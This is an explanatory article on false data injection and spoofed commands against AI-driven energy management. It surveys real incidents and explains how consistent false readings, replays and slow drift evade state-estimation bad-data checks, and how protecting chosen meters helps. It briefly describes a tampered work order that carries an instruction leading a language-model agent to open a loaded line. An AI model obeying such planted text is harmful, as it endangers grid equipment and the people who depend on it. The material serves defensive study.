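# Falsified sensor data and spoofed commands in AI-driven energy management, and how such systems can limit their trust in inputs

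## What an AI energy manager reads, decides and controls

Energy management means matching electricity supply to demand at low cost while keeping every cable, transformer and battery within its limits. Utilities, building owners and data-centre operators have automated much of this work for decades, and are now adding artificial intelligence software that forecasts demand, schedules batteries or suggests which line to switch. This software receives information about the physical system only as data, so an attacker who falsifies a meter reading, forges a command or alters a stored setting can cause a wrong action without breaking into the software itself.

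An *AI supervisor* is the software that reads telemetry (measurements from field devices) and sets or recommends set-points (the values that devices must hold, such as a battery's power output). It is one part of a longer chain, most of which is older than the AI.

### From the sensor to the battery and back

A sensor in a substation measures the current in a cable, and a local controller beside it turns the signal into a number. The controller also holds a battery at its last set-point, even when the link to the control room is down.

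The next layer up, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many sites, shows them to operators and carries commands back out. The energy management system runs on top of SCADA. It turns the readings into a state estimate (a best-fit picture of voltages and power flows), compares that estimate with the equipment limits and works out which generators and batteries should run. The AI supervisor sits inside this system or next to it. Its decisions go back through SCADA and the local controller to a circuit breaker, a transformer or an inverter (the electronics that connect a battery or solar panel to the grid). The next readings show the effect and feed into the next state estimate.

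A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small generator, battery or flexible load on the local grid. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes local grids where DER telemetry reaches the utility's control room through equipment vendors' cloud services and through aggregators, companies that manage many small devices as one. Some of the data the utility uses to monitor its own grid has therefore passed through other companies' computers.

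The layers run at very different speeds.

| Layer | Job | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Protection and primary frequency control | Cut off a faulted line; correct generator output when the grid's frequency drifts | Milliseconds to seconds |
| SCADA | Collect readings, deliver commands | Every few seconds |
| Voltage control and battery scheduling | Keep voltages in range, move stored energy | Seconds to minutes |
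| Rolling dispatch | Revise the generation plan during the day | 15-minute cycle |
| Day-ahead and outage planning | Decide what runs tomorrow and what is out for repair | Hours to days |

Apart from the SCADA row, these time scales follow Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems. They would keep such agents out of the fastest layer because protection equipment has to behave the same way every time and pass a test that proves it. A relay trips an overloaded line without waiting for the AI supervisor, but the relay's own sensor and stored settings can also be wrong.

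In a simple example, a substation feeds two cables, feeder A and feeder B. Each feeder has a meter, and a third meter at the substation measures their combined flow. On an ordinary afternoon, A carries 40 MW, B carries 30 MW and the substation meter reads 70 MW (ignoring losses). Feeder A has a limit of 45 MW, above which the cable overheats. The AI supervisor controls a 10 MW battery on feeder A, which is currently idle. Charging the battery adds to the flow on the feeder, and discharging reduces it. The supervisor can therefore charge the battery at up to 5 MW. It calculates this from the 40 MW reading and the 45 MW limit, and it cannot observe the cable directly.

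The same loop exists at other scales. A microgrid is a small local grid that can disconnect from the main one and run alone, and one controller does most of the jobs in the table. In a building, the set-points are temperatures and fan speeds, and the walls store enough heat that the effects of a bad decision may take an hour to show. Data centres are harder to control because their computing loads can change quickly. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) sketches a reference design for a data-centre control loop in which telemetry feeds AI agents, the agents choose actions, a simulated copy of the site tests each action and a separate system carries it out. Its first step depends on telemetry, as in the other loops.

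### Three kinds of AI supervisor

The most conventional kind is an optimiser with learned forecasts. A machine-learning model predicts demand and prices, and an ordinary mathematical solver then finds the cheapest schedule that respects the limits. For the battery on feeder A, the solver chooses a charging power $b_t$ for each period $t$ (negative when the battery discharges) so as to

$$\min_{b}\ \sum_t \hat p_t\, b_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat L_t + b_t \le 45,$$

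where $\hat p_t$ is the forecast price and $\hat L_t$ the forecast load on the feeder in MW, together with limits on the battery's power and stored energy. Only the quantities with hats are learned. The rest is textbook optimisation, and somebody typed in the 45.

Utilities are now buying machine-learned forecasting. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership between Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, and Google to shift toward AI-driven forecasting. A forecast doesn't control equipment by itself. A solver uses it to build a schedule, which can go to an operator as a recommendation or straight to SCADA as a command. Whoever sets up the system decides which.

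A reinforcement-learning controller does not use an explicit solver. Engineers train a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, until it maps a fixed list of readings directly to an action, and then freeze it. The controller outputs a set-point at every step, and a human sees that set-point only if someone builds in a pause. One example is FOgym, a 2026 framework, cited by Zhang and colleagues, for managing home energy with several learning agents. It is research, and weak evidence that anyone has let a learned policy control live grid equipment.

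The newest kind of AI energy manager is the language-model agent. It takes a request in ordinary language, decides what to look up and calls other programs to do the calculations. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes one called Power Flow Agent, in which the language model interprets the question, passes the network equations to a standard solver and writes an answer using the results.

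California's grid operator, CAISO, has the clearest example in daily use, a language-model assistant that checks maintenance requests. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, an earlier account of the pilot by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, said the assistant's suggestions would remain advisory. The tool has since gone live, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Each night it reviews more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service the next day, in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro works for the company that sells the tool, so the performance figures deserve some caution. More importantly, both accounts agree that the tool only advises.

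*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists five language-model agents from the research literature and marks four of them as executing actions. For at least two of the five, GridMind and Grid-Agent, "executing" appears to mean changing a simulated grid. Zhang and colleagues, who cite both as prototypes, report that the few existing prototypes close their loop on a simulator.

Zhang and colleagues argue for more automation because a person who must digest and approve every output cannot keep pace with a 15-minute dispatch cycle. For dispatch, they propose that the operator check only selected stages. For voltage control and battery scheduling, where there is even less time, the operator would set limits on the system's behaviour and step in only when it exceeds them. They base this on the structure of the job and do not measure any operators. By contrast, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration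 of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Both concerns apply to the battery on feeder A, which is small and fast enough to make automation tempting but can still overload a cable.

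Utilities may not be able to settle the matter from their own records. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did or why.

### What the system takes on trust

The inputs fall into three groups: measurements, commands and configuration.

Measurements are the readings of power, current, voltage and temperature, along with the status of switches. Engineers usually state voltage per unit (pu), as a fraction of its nominal value. Xia treats 0.95 to 1.05 pu as safe, which is 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. Load forecasts also count as measurements in practice, because the state estimate uses them where there is no meter.

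A command is an instruction to change something. The AI supervisor receives commands, such as an operator's request to let solar plants export more, and also issues them to equipment such as batteries. An attacker can forge commands to or from the supervisor. If an attacker forges a command from the supervisor to a battery, the battery may do the wrong thing even though the supervisor computed the right answer.

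Configuration is stored data that the system rarely rechecks, such as device parameters, alarm limits, network maps and firmware. It includes the 45 MW limit, the record of which phase a solar unit connects to (local grids distribute power over three separate phases), and the registry entry showing that an inverter's automatic voltage correction is on. A false setting stays in place until somebody checks it, whereas a false measurement lasts only until the next correct reading replaces it.

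Language-model agents blur these groups because text they read as information can act as a command. A reinforcement-learning policy reads a fixed row of numbers, so an attacker cannot insert written instructions into its input. A language-model agent also reads work orders, equipment descriptions and alarm notes. Rafy describes a tampered work order that contains an instruction to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code.

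### Random error and chosen error

Every one of these inputs is a little wrong on a good day, and control engineers have long experience with that. Random errors point in different directions, so they shrink when one averages them. If each of $n$ readings has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and someone has also added a fixed offset $b$ to all of them, then the average has

$$\text{expected error } b, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sigma/\sqrt{n}.$$

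Averaging more readings reduces random error but does not remove a consistent bias. In Xia's test system, SCADA power readings carry random error of about 1%. On feeder A that is 0.4 MW, and averaging 16 readings of a steady load reduces it to 0.1 MW. If an attacker subtracts 4 MW from every reading, the average of those 16 readings is still 4 MW too low, but its small random error makes it look very precise.

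Equipment that nobody has tampered with can have fixed offsets too. Xia models customers' smart meters with a fixed error of 0.3% for each meter, plus an error of 0.1% that varies from one reading to the next. Averaging repeated readings from one meter removes only the varying error. Averaging across many meters also removes much of the fixed error, because some meters happen to read high and others low. An attacker who controls those meters can bias them all in the same direction, and adding more meters of the same kind then doesn't help.

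An attacker can also choose errors that fit the other data. The crude attack on feeder A fails a simple check, because 36 and 30 MW do not add up to the 70 MW at the substation. A more careful attacker can try to make the sums match, which random noise does not do. An attacker can also falsify an input where large errors are normal. Xia gives load forecasts an ordinary error of 30%, so a forecast that is 10% off would look normal, while the same error on a SCADA reading would be ten standard deviations out.

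The data often do not show whether a bad input came from an attack or an accident, so strong defences cannot reliably be saved for attacks. Suppose the limit for feeder A should be 45 MW but is stored as 54 MW. An engineer may have swapped the digits by mistake, or an intruder may have changed them on purpose. Either way, the AI supervisor will allow 9 MW too much. Xia makes the general point that malicious and accidental parameter changes look the same in the evidence, and concludes that a check on the system's actions has to cope with both.

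Intent still affects how an operator should respond. A typing error is probably isolated, but an intruder who changed one setting may have changed others, so an operator who suspects an intruder has reason to doubt much more than that one number. Login records or a phone call to the engineer may show which it was, but the AI supervisor can't tell from the 54 alone, and it has to decide what to do with the battery before anyone has made the call.

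## What recorded attacks on energy systems falsified

Investigators have published detailed accounts of only a handful of attacks on energy systems. In these cases, attackers mostly sent equipment unauthorised commands or corrupted its settings, and seldom falsified measurements. The victims ran ordinary automation under human operators, so the cases show which inputs attackers have reached, but not how an AI supervisor would have responded.

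### False measurements

The best-documented falsification of measurements is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enrich uranium. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German control-system security consultant Ralph Langner, explains how one version worked. The malware ran on the controllers that kept gas pressure in the centrifuges within safe limits. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure. The operators saw normal readings on their screens. The alarm software and the controllers' own program also received the replayed values, so neither reacted to the rising pressure.

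Each replayed value had once been a true reading from the right sensor, so a check on one value at a time would have passed it. Real sensor noise does not repeat exactly every 21 seconds, but detecting the repetition requires comparing readings over time.

The amount of damage done by the replay version is unknown. In 2010 analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, linked Stuxnet to the removal of about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009. They inferred this from international inspectors' records and connected the loss to a different part of the code, which changed the centrifuges' speed. Stuxnet therefore proves that attackers can build a working replay of sensor data, but it is weaker evidence of what a replay achieves.

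The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning written with six other agencies, describes a campaign that had begun by March 2026. A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as a pump or a turbine. The agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran, which reached controllers that their owners had connected directly to the internet.

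The attackers manipulated the data on operators' displays. They also changed or deleted logic in project files, which hold the program and settings that engineers load onto a controller. At one victim, the FBI found a replacement file that still contained the logic for running the downstream equipment, but with added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that the attackers' changes had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could enter an unsafe condition without warning. On feeder A, an intruder could get a similar result by deleting the overload alarm, without falsifying any meter readings.

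Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The agencies list energy among the targeted sectors, along with water and local government, but do not break down the effects by sector, so it is unclear whether operators at any energy site saw false numbers. It is also unclear whether the false data reached software as well as screens. Software that reads the underlying database still gets the true value if an attacker changes only what a screen shows, but both it and the operator are misled if the attacker changes the value in the controller.

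In August 2026 five US agencies issued a further warning, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), about a widely used family of controllers. The agencies described attackers using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to explore controllers and develop ways of attacking them. Energy was one of the six sectors the attackers targeted most. The scripts can both read and write a controller's memory, so someone who has used one to study a plant can also use it to change the plant's data. The agencies listed safety incidents and equipment damage as possible results, but did not report that either had happened. They judged that the attackers were preparing for later disruption.

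### Unauthorised commands

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. It was the first blackout that investigators publicly traced to a cyberattack. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), published by the US industrial-control emergency team ICS-CERT, draws on a US government team's interviews with staff at the companies. It reports that intruders took remote control of the operators' systems and used genuine control software to open circuit breakers.

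The breakers opened because the commands were correctly formed and came through the companies' own systems. Checking which machine had sent them would have revealed nothing wrong. The intruders also corrupted the firmware of devices that connected the substations to the control room, which made it harder to close the breakers remotely. Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within several hours.

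A year later, on 17 December 2016, an automated attack cut power at a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour, interrupting roughly a fifth of the city's electricity consumption. The security company ESET analysed malware in *Win32/Industroyer* (2017) and thought it highly probable that the attackers had used it. The malware could send commands to breakers in the grid's own communication protocols. Engineers designed those protocols decades ago for closed networks, and a device that uses their basic form will accept a well-formed command without checking who sent it.

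Joe Slowik of Dragos, a US industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the attackers had tried to disable protective relays as well as cause the outage. Crews restoring power would then have reconnected unprotected equipment, which a fault could have damaged. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, a control system that relies on relays as a fast protection against its own mistakes has to allow for attacks on the relays too.

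The attack closest to the subject of false inputs was on a district heating system in Lviv, in western Ukraine. In January 2024, it left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for about two days in freezing weather. Dragos analysed the case in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (2024), partly using information from a Ukrainian state cybersecurity centre. The attackers sent commands that made the system's controllers report inaccurate measurements, which caused the heating system to operate incorrectly. They had also installed older firmware that lacked the monitoring functions the operator used, so staff could see less of what was happening.

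Attacks cannot always be sorted by the type of input they falsified. In Lviv, the attackers used commands and altered firmware to produce false measurements. The attack is also the clearest public example of automation in an energy system acting wrongly because of false readings. The public account doesn't include those readings, so outsiders cannot tell how large the errors were or whether a simple range check would have caught them.

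### Destroyed configuration and lost communications

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck energy sites across Poland. The main official account, *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyber-emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. CERT Polska's later *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added a previously unpublicized attack on a second combined heat and power (CHP) plant.

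| Target | What the attackers did | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Loaded corrupted firmware onto controllers or deleted their files; reset communication devices | Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely; generation continued |
| Large CHP plant that heats almost 500,000 customers | Tried to wipe computers on the company's network | Security software blocked the attempt |
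| Smaller CHP plant that heats about 50,000 residents | Stopped process controllers and locked them with a password | A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down for a short time; customers kept their heat and electricity |

The attackers in Poland falsified very little. They could have sent grid operators false output figures from the wind and solar farms, but CERT Polska's account describes only destruction there. Missing data is easier to notice than false data, but a control system still needs something to use in its place. If it keeps using the last value it received, that value will soon be wrong.

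The corrupted firmware was a kind of false input, since the controllers accepted it as a valid update. Some controllers could check a firmware file's digital signature to see whether the manufacturer had approved it. CERT Polska found that none of the affected farms had turned this feature on, and a known flaw might have let the attackers bypass it anyway. The attackers also changed the network addresses of communication devices to unreachable ones to slow repairs.

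Accounts of the attack's severity differ somewhat. According to The Hacker News, Dragos found that the attackers had disabled key equipment beyond repair, but it could not tell whether they had also tried to issue operational commands. CERT Polska said the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, but concluded that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. When the EU and Britain announced sanctions in July 2026, Euronews (2026) quoted a statement that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. That is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's conclusion about the grid. CERT Polska's own figure of nearly half a million refers to the large CHP plant's heating customers.

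Sources also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the July sanctions announcement named the same unit. Dragos and ESET had pointed to a different Russian group, with moderate confidence. The physical findings do not depend on which group it was.

The smaller CHP plant is the more instructive case for deciding how far to trust an input. Contractors were doing maintenance there that day, so the plant's owner assumed they had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew of the other attacks. The investigation took more than three months, partly because the staff had restored the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups, which got the turbine running sooner but erased the logs. The intruder had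 also wrecked the device used to get in. Recovery began at about 7:30 a.m., and the intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10, so the attacker could still reach the equipment while the staff were reloading settings.

The attackers broke into a wind farm and moved from there to the CHP plant through a private mobile-data network that the distribution operator managed. Both sites used this network to communicate with the operator, and a configuration mistake let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a route, and advises plants to treat these networks as untrusted. A control room that compared readings from the two sites might have considered them independent sources, although one intruder could reach both.

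Attackers used a similar method against American water utilities in the summer of 2026. According to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’*, they changed the network addresses of internet-connected controllers and set new passwords. Several utilities could no longer monitor their equipment, and some of it shut down. Energy sites also use this general type of controller.

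### Events with no published method

A small British power plant was out of action for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack. The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said there had been no risk to the wider energy system. The Telegraph, which broke the story, blamed hackers affiliated with Iran. According to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, the government has not formally attributed the attack to anyone. It also has not named the plant or explained how the attackers got in.

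A former adviser to Britain's signals-intelligence agency told Help Net Security that nothing had been released about how the attack happened (*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The attackers could have caused the four-day outage by sending a stop command, altering a controller's settings or locking the staff out of their computers. The staff may also have shut the plant down themselves as a precaution. The case is evidence that a cyberattack can keep a small generator offline for days, but it gives no evidence about whether any data was falsified.

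The Next Web reported that a government source had told the Telegraph the plant was well below the size at which operators must by law report cyber incidents. An automated energy manager is likely to control many small generators and batteries. If most of them fall below such thresholds, many attacks on them will be missing from the public record.

Even less is public about the blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the city's lights, and some press reports described a cyber operation, but these claims are unconfirmed. Without a technical account, outsiders cannot tell whether the operation falsified any input to the grid's control systems or how much of the outage came from physical damage.

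### No confirmed case with an AI supervisor

There is no confirmed public case of falsified telemetry misleading an AI supervisor in an energy system. Researchers have found flaws in solar and battery equipment and modelled attacks on whole fleets of it, but those are demonstrations. The 2026 incident record does include attackers' use of AI, in the scripts that the NSA and its partners described.

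One likely reason is a shortage of targets, since most known language-model agents only act on simulations or give advice. Attackers have also had easier options. In Ukraine they could open breakers directly, and in Poland default passwords let them into much of the equipment. An attacker with that much access has little need to design believable false readings and wait for software to make a mistake.

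If these explanations are right, more such attacks should occur as AI supervisors take over more equipment and owners close off the easier routes. The absence of cases so far is only weak evidence that the attack is difficult or that it has never happened. A successful attack might look like a bad forecast or a poor scheduling decision, and the Polish CHP plant's owner initially mistook even a stopped turbine for a contractor's error. Investigators there could at least work backwards from logs on other parts of the network. Doing the same for an AI supervisor would require a record of its inputs and decisions, which most utilities reportedly lack.

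## Why consistent false measurements pass the standard checks

Control room operators were checking measurements for errors long before they worried about attackers. The checks use the laws of circuit physics to test whether the readings are possible in combination. A broken meter's readings are usually inconsistent with those of nearby meters, so the checks catch them. An attacker who can change several readings together can keep them consistent, so that the false readings pass.

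### How a control room tests its readings

A state estimate starts from the equation

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, and $x$ is the *state*, a list of $n$ unknown numbers that together describe the grid. The matrix $H$ gives the readings that perfect meters would show for any state, and $e$ holds the meters' errors. On a large grid the state usually consists of voltages. For feeders A and B it is just the two true flows, and the equation becomes

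$$\begin{pmatrix} z_A \\ z_B \\ z_{\text{total}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_A \\ x_B \end{pmatrix} + e.$$

There are three readings and only two unknowns, and the spare reading is what makes checking possible.

The estimator picks the state that fits the readings best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. This method, weighted least squares, has the solution

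$$\hat x = (H^{\mathsf T} W H)^{-1} H^{\mathsf T} W z,$$

where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of meter $i$. The residuals are $r = z - H\hat x$. If the three meters are equally accurate, the estimator spreads any mismatch evenly. When the substation meter reads 3 MW more than the two feeders together, the estimator raises each feeder by 1 MW and lowers the total by 1 MW, so every residual is 1 MW in size.

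Control rooms commonly use two bad-data tests. The chi-square test adds up the squared residuals, each scaled by its meter's typical error:

$$J = \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the errors are random and normally distributed, $J$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom (one, for the feeders). Engineers can therefore set the alarm at a level that untampered readings exceed only 1% of the time. The largest-normalised-residual test divides each residual by the standard deviation that random errors would give it, and raises an alarm if the largest result passes a threshold such as 3. Engineers then discard the reading with the largest normalised residual and estimate again, repeating this until the remaining readings pass, a procedure that dates from 1970.

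Suppose each meter has a typical error of 0.5 MW and an attacker lowers only feeder A's reading, so that true flows of 40, 30 and 70 MW are reported as 36, 30 and 70. Then $J$ is about 21, above the alarm level of 6.6, and the largest normalised residual is 4.6. Both tests raise an alarm. But because there is only one spare reading, all three normalised residuals are equal, so the tests do not show which meter is wrong.

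### Errors that fit the equations

On a hotter afternoon, feeder A carries 50 MW and feeder B carries 30 MW, so the substation total is 80 MW. Feeder A is 5 MW over its 45 MW limit, and its cable is overheating. An attacker lowers the readings for feeder A and the total by 10 MW each, so the control room receives 40 MW for feeder A, 30 MW for feeder B and 70 MW for the total. The feeder readings still add up to the total, so all three residuals are zero and the state estimate puts feeder A at 40 MW. The AI supervisor then calculates that feeder A has 5 MW of spare capacity.

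Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Suppose the attacker adds a list of errors $a$ to the readings, and $a = Hc$ for some $c$. The new estimate is

$$\hat x_a = (H^{\mathsf T} W H)^{-1} H^{\mathsf T} W (z + Hc) = \hat x + c,$$

and the new residuals are

$$z + Hc - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x.$$

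The estimate moves by $c$ and every residual stays the same. In the example, $c$ is $-10$ MW for feeder A and zero for feeder B, so $a$ is $(-10, 0, -10)$. The proof holds for $c$ of any size.

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) checked the result numerically on a standard simulated network with 14 buses (connection points such as substations). The overall residual was 0.0039 with or without the attack, and the difference of about $10^{-14}$ was rounding error.

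Engineers already knew that two bad readings can agree with each other and give a good reading the largest normalised residual, in which case the 1970 procedure discards the good one. Researchers had developed more elaborate methods for such cases, but Liu and colleagues pointed out that those methods run only after the residuals have triggered an alarm.

Adding meters provides limited protection. The number of independent ways an attacker can shift the estimate undetected equals the number of unknowns in the state, regardless of how many meters there are. Extra meters increase the number of readings the attacker has to alter, but that number can stay small. In a simulated 300-bus network with 1,122 meters, falsifying one chosen state variable required altering only 10 meters in most cases.

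### What the attacker has to know

The 2009 proof assumes that the attacker knows $H$, can change the necessary readings before the estimator uses them, and faces an estimator that uses the DC model, a linear approximation. In a longer article under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) called the first two requirements strong. The network's configuration changes often because of maintenance and faults, and normally only the control centre has the current version. They also thought experienced operators might notice something odd, but that safeguard is lost if an AI supervisor acts on the state estimate without consulting anyone.

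More accurate estimators use the full nonlinear equations (the AC model), $z = h(x) + e$. According to Hoque and colleagues, an attack designed for the linear model generally changes the AC residuals. But an attacker can still leave the residuals unchanged by adding $h(x_a) - h(x)$ to the readings, which makes them the readings of a different but physically possible state $x_a$. To do this, the attacker must know the current state as well as the network.

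Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the readings that physics allows as a curved surface inside the much larger space of all possible readings. A residual test measures how far the received readings lie from that surface, so it cannot detect false readings that lie on it. They conclude that this limit comes from the test itself, regardless of the attacker's method or knowledge.

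They also used software to learn the shape of the surface from past readings, without the network's parameters, and tested this method on six simulated networks with 14 to 200 buses. An attacker with enough past data may therefore not need to know $H$. Outside analytics companies increasingly process such data, which gives an attacker more places to steal it from. The measurements in these tests were simulated, although the simulations used real consumption patterns.

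*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence against attacks that learn from old data. Its detector uses the physical constraints on flows around the network's known loops. It can expose a learned imitation that is slightly wrong, but not an exact $a = Hc$, which satisfies the network's equations around every loop.

Other information can limit how much an attacker can falsify. *Impacts of Bad Data on the PMU based Line Outage Detection* (2015) notes that a control centre would doubt very large false data because it also forecasts the load. How much this helps depends on the forecast's accuracy. If the forecast for feeder A is 50 MW and the false reading is 40 MW, the 20% gap would attract no attention on a local grid like Xia's, where the typical forecast error is 30%.

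### Protecting a few meters

A utility that cannot secure every meter might secure some of them so that an attacker cannot change their readings, but which ones it chooses matters a great deal.

Protecting only the substation meter does not prevent this attack, even though that meter measures everything that flows into both feeders. If the true flows are 50 MW on feeder A and 30 MW on feeder B, the protected meter reads 80 MW. The attacker can still report 40 MW on each feeder. These false readings also add up to 80 MW, so the residuals are zero, but the estimate assigns 10 MW of feeder A's load to feeder B and hides feeder A's overload as before.

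If the utility also protects feeder B's meter, this attack no longer works. The protected readings are 80 MW for the total and 30 MW for feeder B, so feeder A must be carrying 50 MW, and a false reading of 40 MW leaves a mismatch of 10 MW. Protecting any two of the three meters is enough, because any two readings determine both feeder flows.

In general, the protected readings must determine the whole state on their own. That is, if $H_S$ contains the rows of $H$ for the protected meters, then $H_S c = 0$ must have no solution except $c = 0$. The utility must therefore protect at least as many readings as there are unknowns. For the AC version of their 14-bus network, Hoque and colleagues used 72 readings to estimate 27 unknowns, so full protection would cover at least 27 of the 72.

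Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, look for the smallest set of meters that protects the state variables a utility cares about. They treat this as a variant of the Steiner tree problem, which is to connect chosen points in a network using links with the smallest total weight. Solving it exactly takes a lot of computation on large networks, so they also give a faster approximation, which they report is almost as good. Protecting only part of the state can require far fewer meters. If the utility only needs to know whether feeder A is overloaded, protecting feeder A's meter is enough. An attacker could still falsify the readings for feeder B and the total together, but the estimate for feeder A would stay close to the truth.

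Protecting meters does not expose very small falsifications. With a typical error of 0.5 MW per meter, the mismatch has to reach about 2.6 MW before a normalised residual exceeds 3, so a falsification of 1 MW will usually go unnoticed. The protected meters must also be out of an attacker's reach, so two meters on a shared network like the one in Poland would offer little protection.

### Measurements with too much influence

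An attacker doesn't always need to change several readings. Sometimes one is enough, because the estimator has nothing accurate to compare it with.

Suppose the substation meter fails and the utility replaces its reading with a load forecast of 70 MW, which has a typical error of 30%, or 21 MW. The estimator still has three numbers for two unknowns, so it nominally has the same redundancy as before. Now an attacker lowers feeder A's reading by 10 MW and changes nothing else. The estimator gives feeder A's meter far more weight than the forecast, so it lowers its estimate of feeder A by 9.994 MW. The change adds only about 0.006 MW to that meter's residual.

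Statisticians call this property *leverage*. The leverage $\ell_i$ of reading $i$ is the fraction of any change in that reading that the estimator passes on to its own estimate of the same quantity. The rest, $1 - \ell_i$, appears in the residual. With three equally accurate meters, each has a leverage of two-thirds. With the forecast in place of the substation meter, feeder A's leverage is above 0.999. Normalising the residual doesn't solve the problem, because a false change of size $\delta$ moves the normalised residual by only

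$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma_i}\sqrt{1-\ell_i}.$$

For the 10 MW lie this comes to about 0.5, far below any alarm.

This situation is common in local grids because they have few accurate meters. In Xia's test system, the median $1 - \ell_i$ is 0.010 for the active power reported by solar units, 0.024 for their reactive power and 0.065 for load forecasts. Each solar unit's power reading has a typical error of 1% of the unit's rating. By the formula above, a false change of 10% of the rating would move a typical unit's normalised residual by about 1, while the alarm threshold is 4. The bad-data tests were working properly. On clean data, the chi-square test gave false alarms 0.3% of the time, below the 1% it was set for.

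Leverage can also come from the network itself. *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021), a review, says that flow meters tend to have high leverage when they are on lines whose impedance differs greatly from that of other lines. *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018) tested such a case on a three-bus network where one line had about a tenth of the others' reactance. The researchers corrupted two high-leverage measurements, one at a time. Their estimation method found both errors, which the largest-normalised-residual test had missed. Better estimators can therefore catch an isolated error that the standard test misses, but false readings that are consistent with one another leave no discrepancy to detect.

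A reading whose leverage is exactly 1 is a *critical measurement*. Its residual is always zero, and without it part of the state is unknown. *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (2012) shows that high leverage does not reliably identify every weak point. The paper uses a *security index*, the smallest number of readings an attacker must alter to change a given reading without affecting any residual. A critical measurement has an index of 1. In the paper's example, two other measurements that looked redundant also had low indices, so a utility that protected only the critical one would have left them exposed.

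### Replayed data and slow drift

An attacker can produce consistent readings without knowing any equations by replaying old ones. The three feeder readings from an ordinary afternoon were all true at the same time, so they satisfy $z = Hx + e$, including their original noise. If an attacker records them and sends them again on the hot afternoon, the residuals look normal. Replaying only feeder A's reading would fail as soon as the real total moved away from the recorded one. A full replay can also fail if operators have switched lines since the recording, because the old readings fit the $H$ from before the switch.

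A long recording is harder to recognise than Stuxnet's 21-second loop. It may still not match the weather or the time of day, and if the operator makes a small change as a test, the recording won't show the effect.

An attacker can replay recorded measurements to fake an emergency as well as to hide one. In *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*, Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who replayed the currents recorded during a real fault, which would make the relay disconnect a healthy transformer.

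False readings that drift slowly can pass a different kind of check. Many systems compare each new reading with a forecast based on the last few, so a sudden drop from 50 to 40 MW would raise an alarm. If the false readings fall by 0.1 MW at a time, each step is smaller than the meter's ordinary error and raises no alarm. After 100 readings, the estimate is 10 MW too low. At one reading every four seconds, this takes less than seven minutes.

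Hoque and colleagues measured the effect with two detectors on a simulated 118-bus network. The first forecasts the next value from the recent trend and adds up the forecast errors over time. When the false values change slowly enough, the forecast follows the false trend and the errors shrink back to normal. The second checks whether the estimated state resembles past normal states, regardless of how fast it changes. They set both detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate, which is high for a check that runs all day. When the false voltage angle moved by 0.02 degrees per step, the first detector caught 14% of attacks and the second caught 48%. At 0.05 degrees per step or faster, the second caught all of them.

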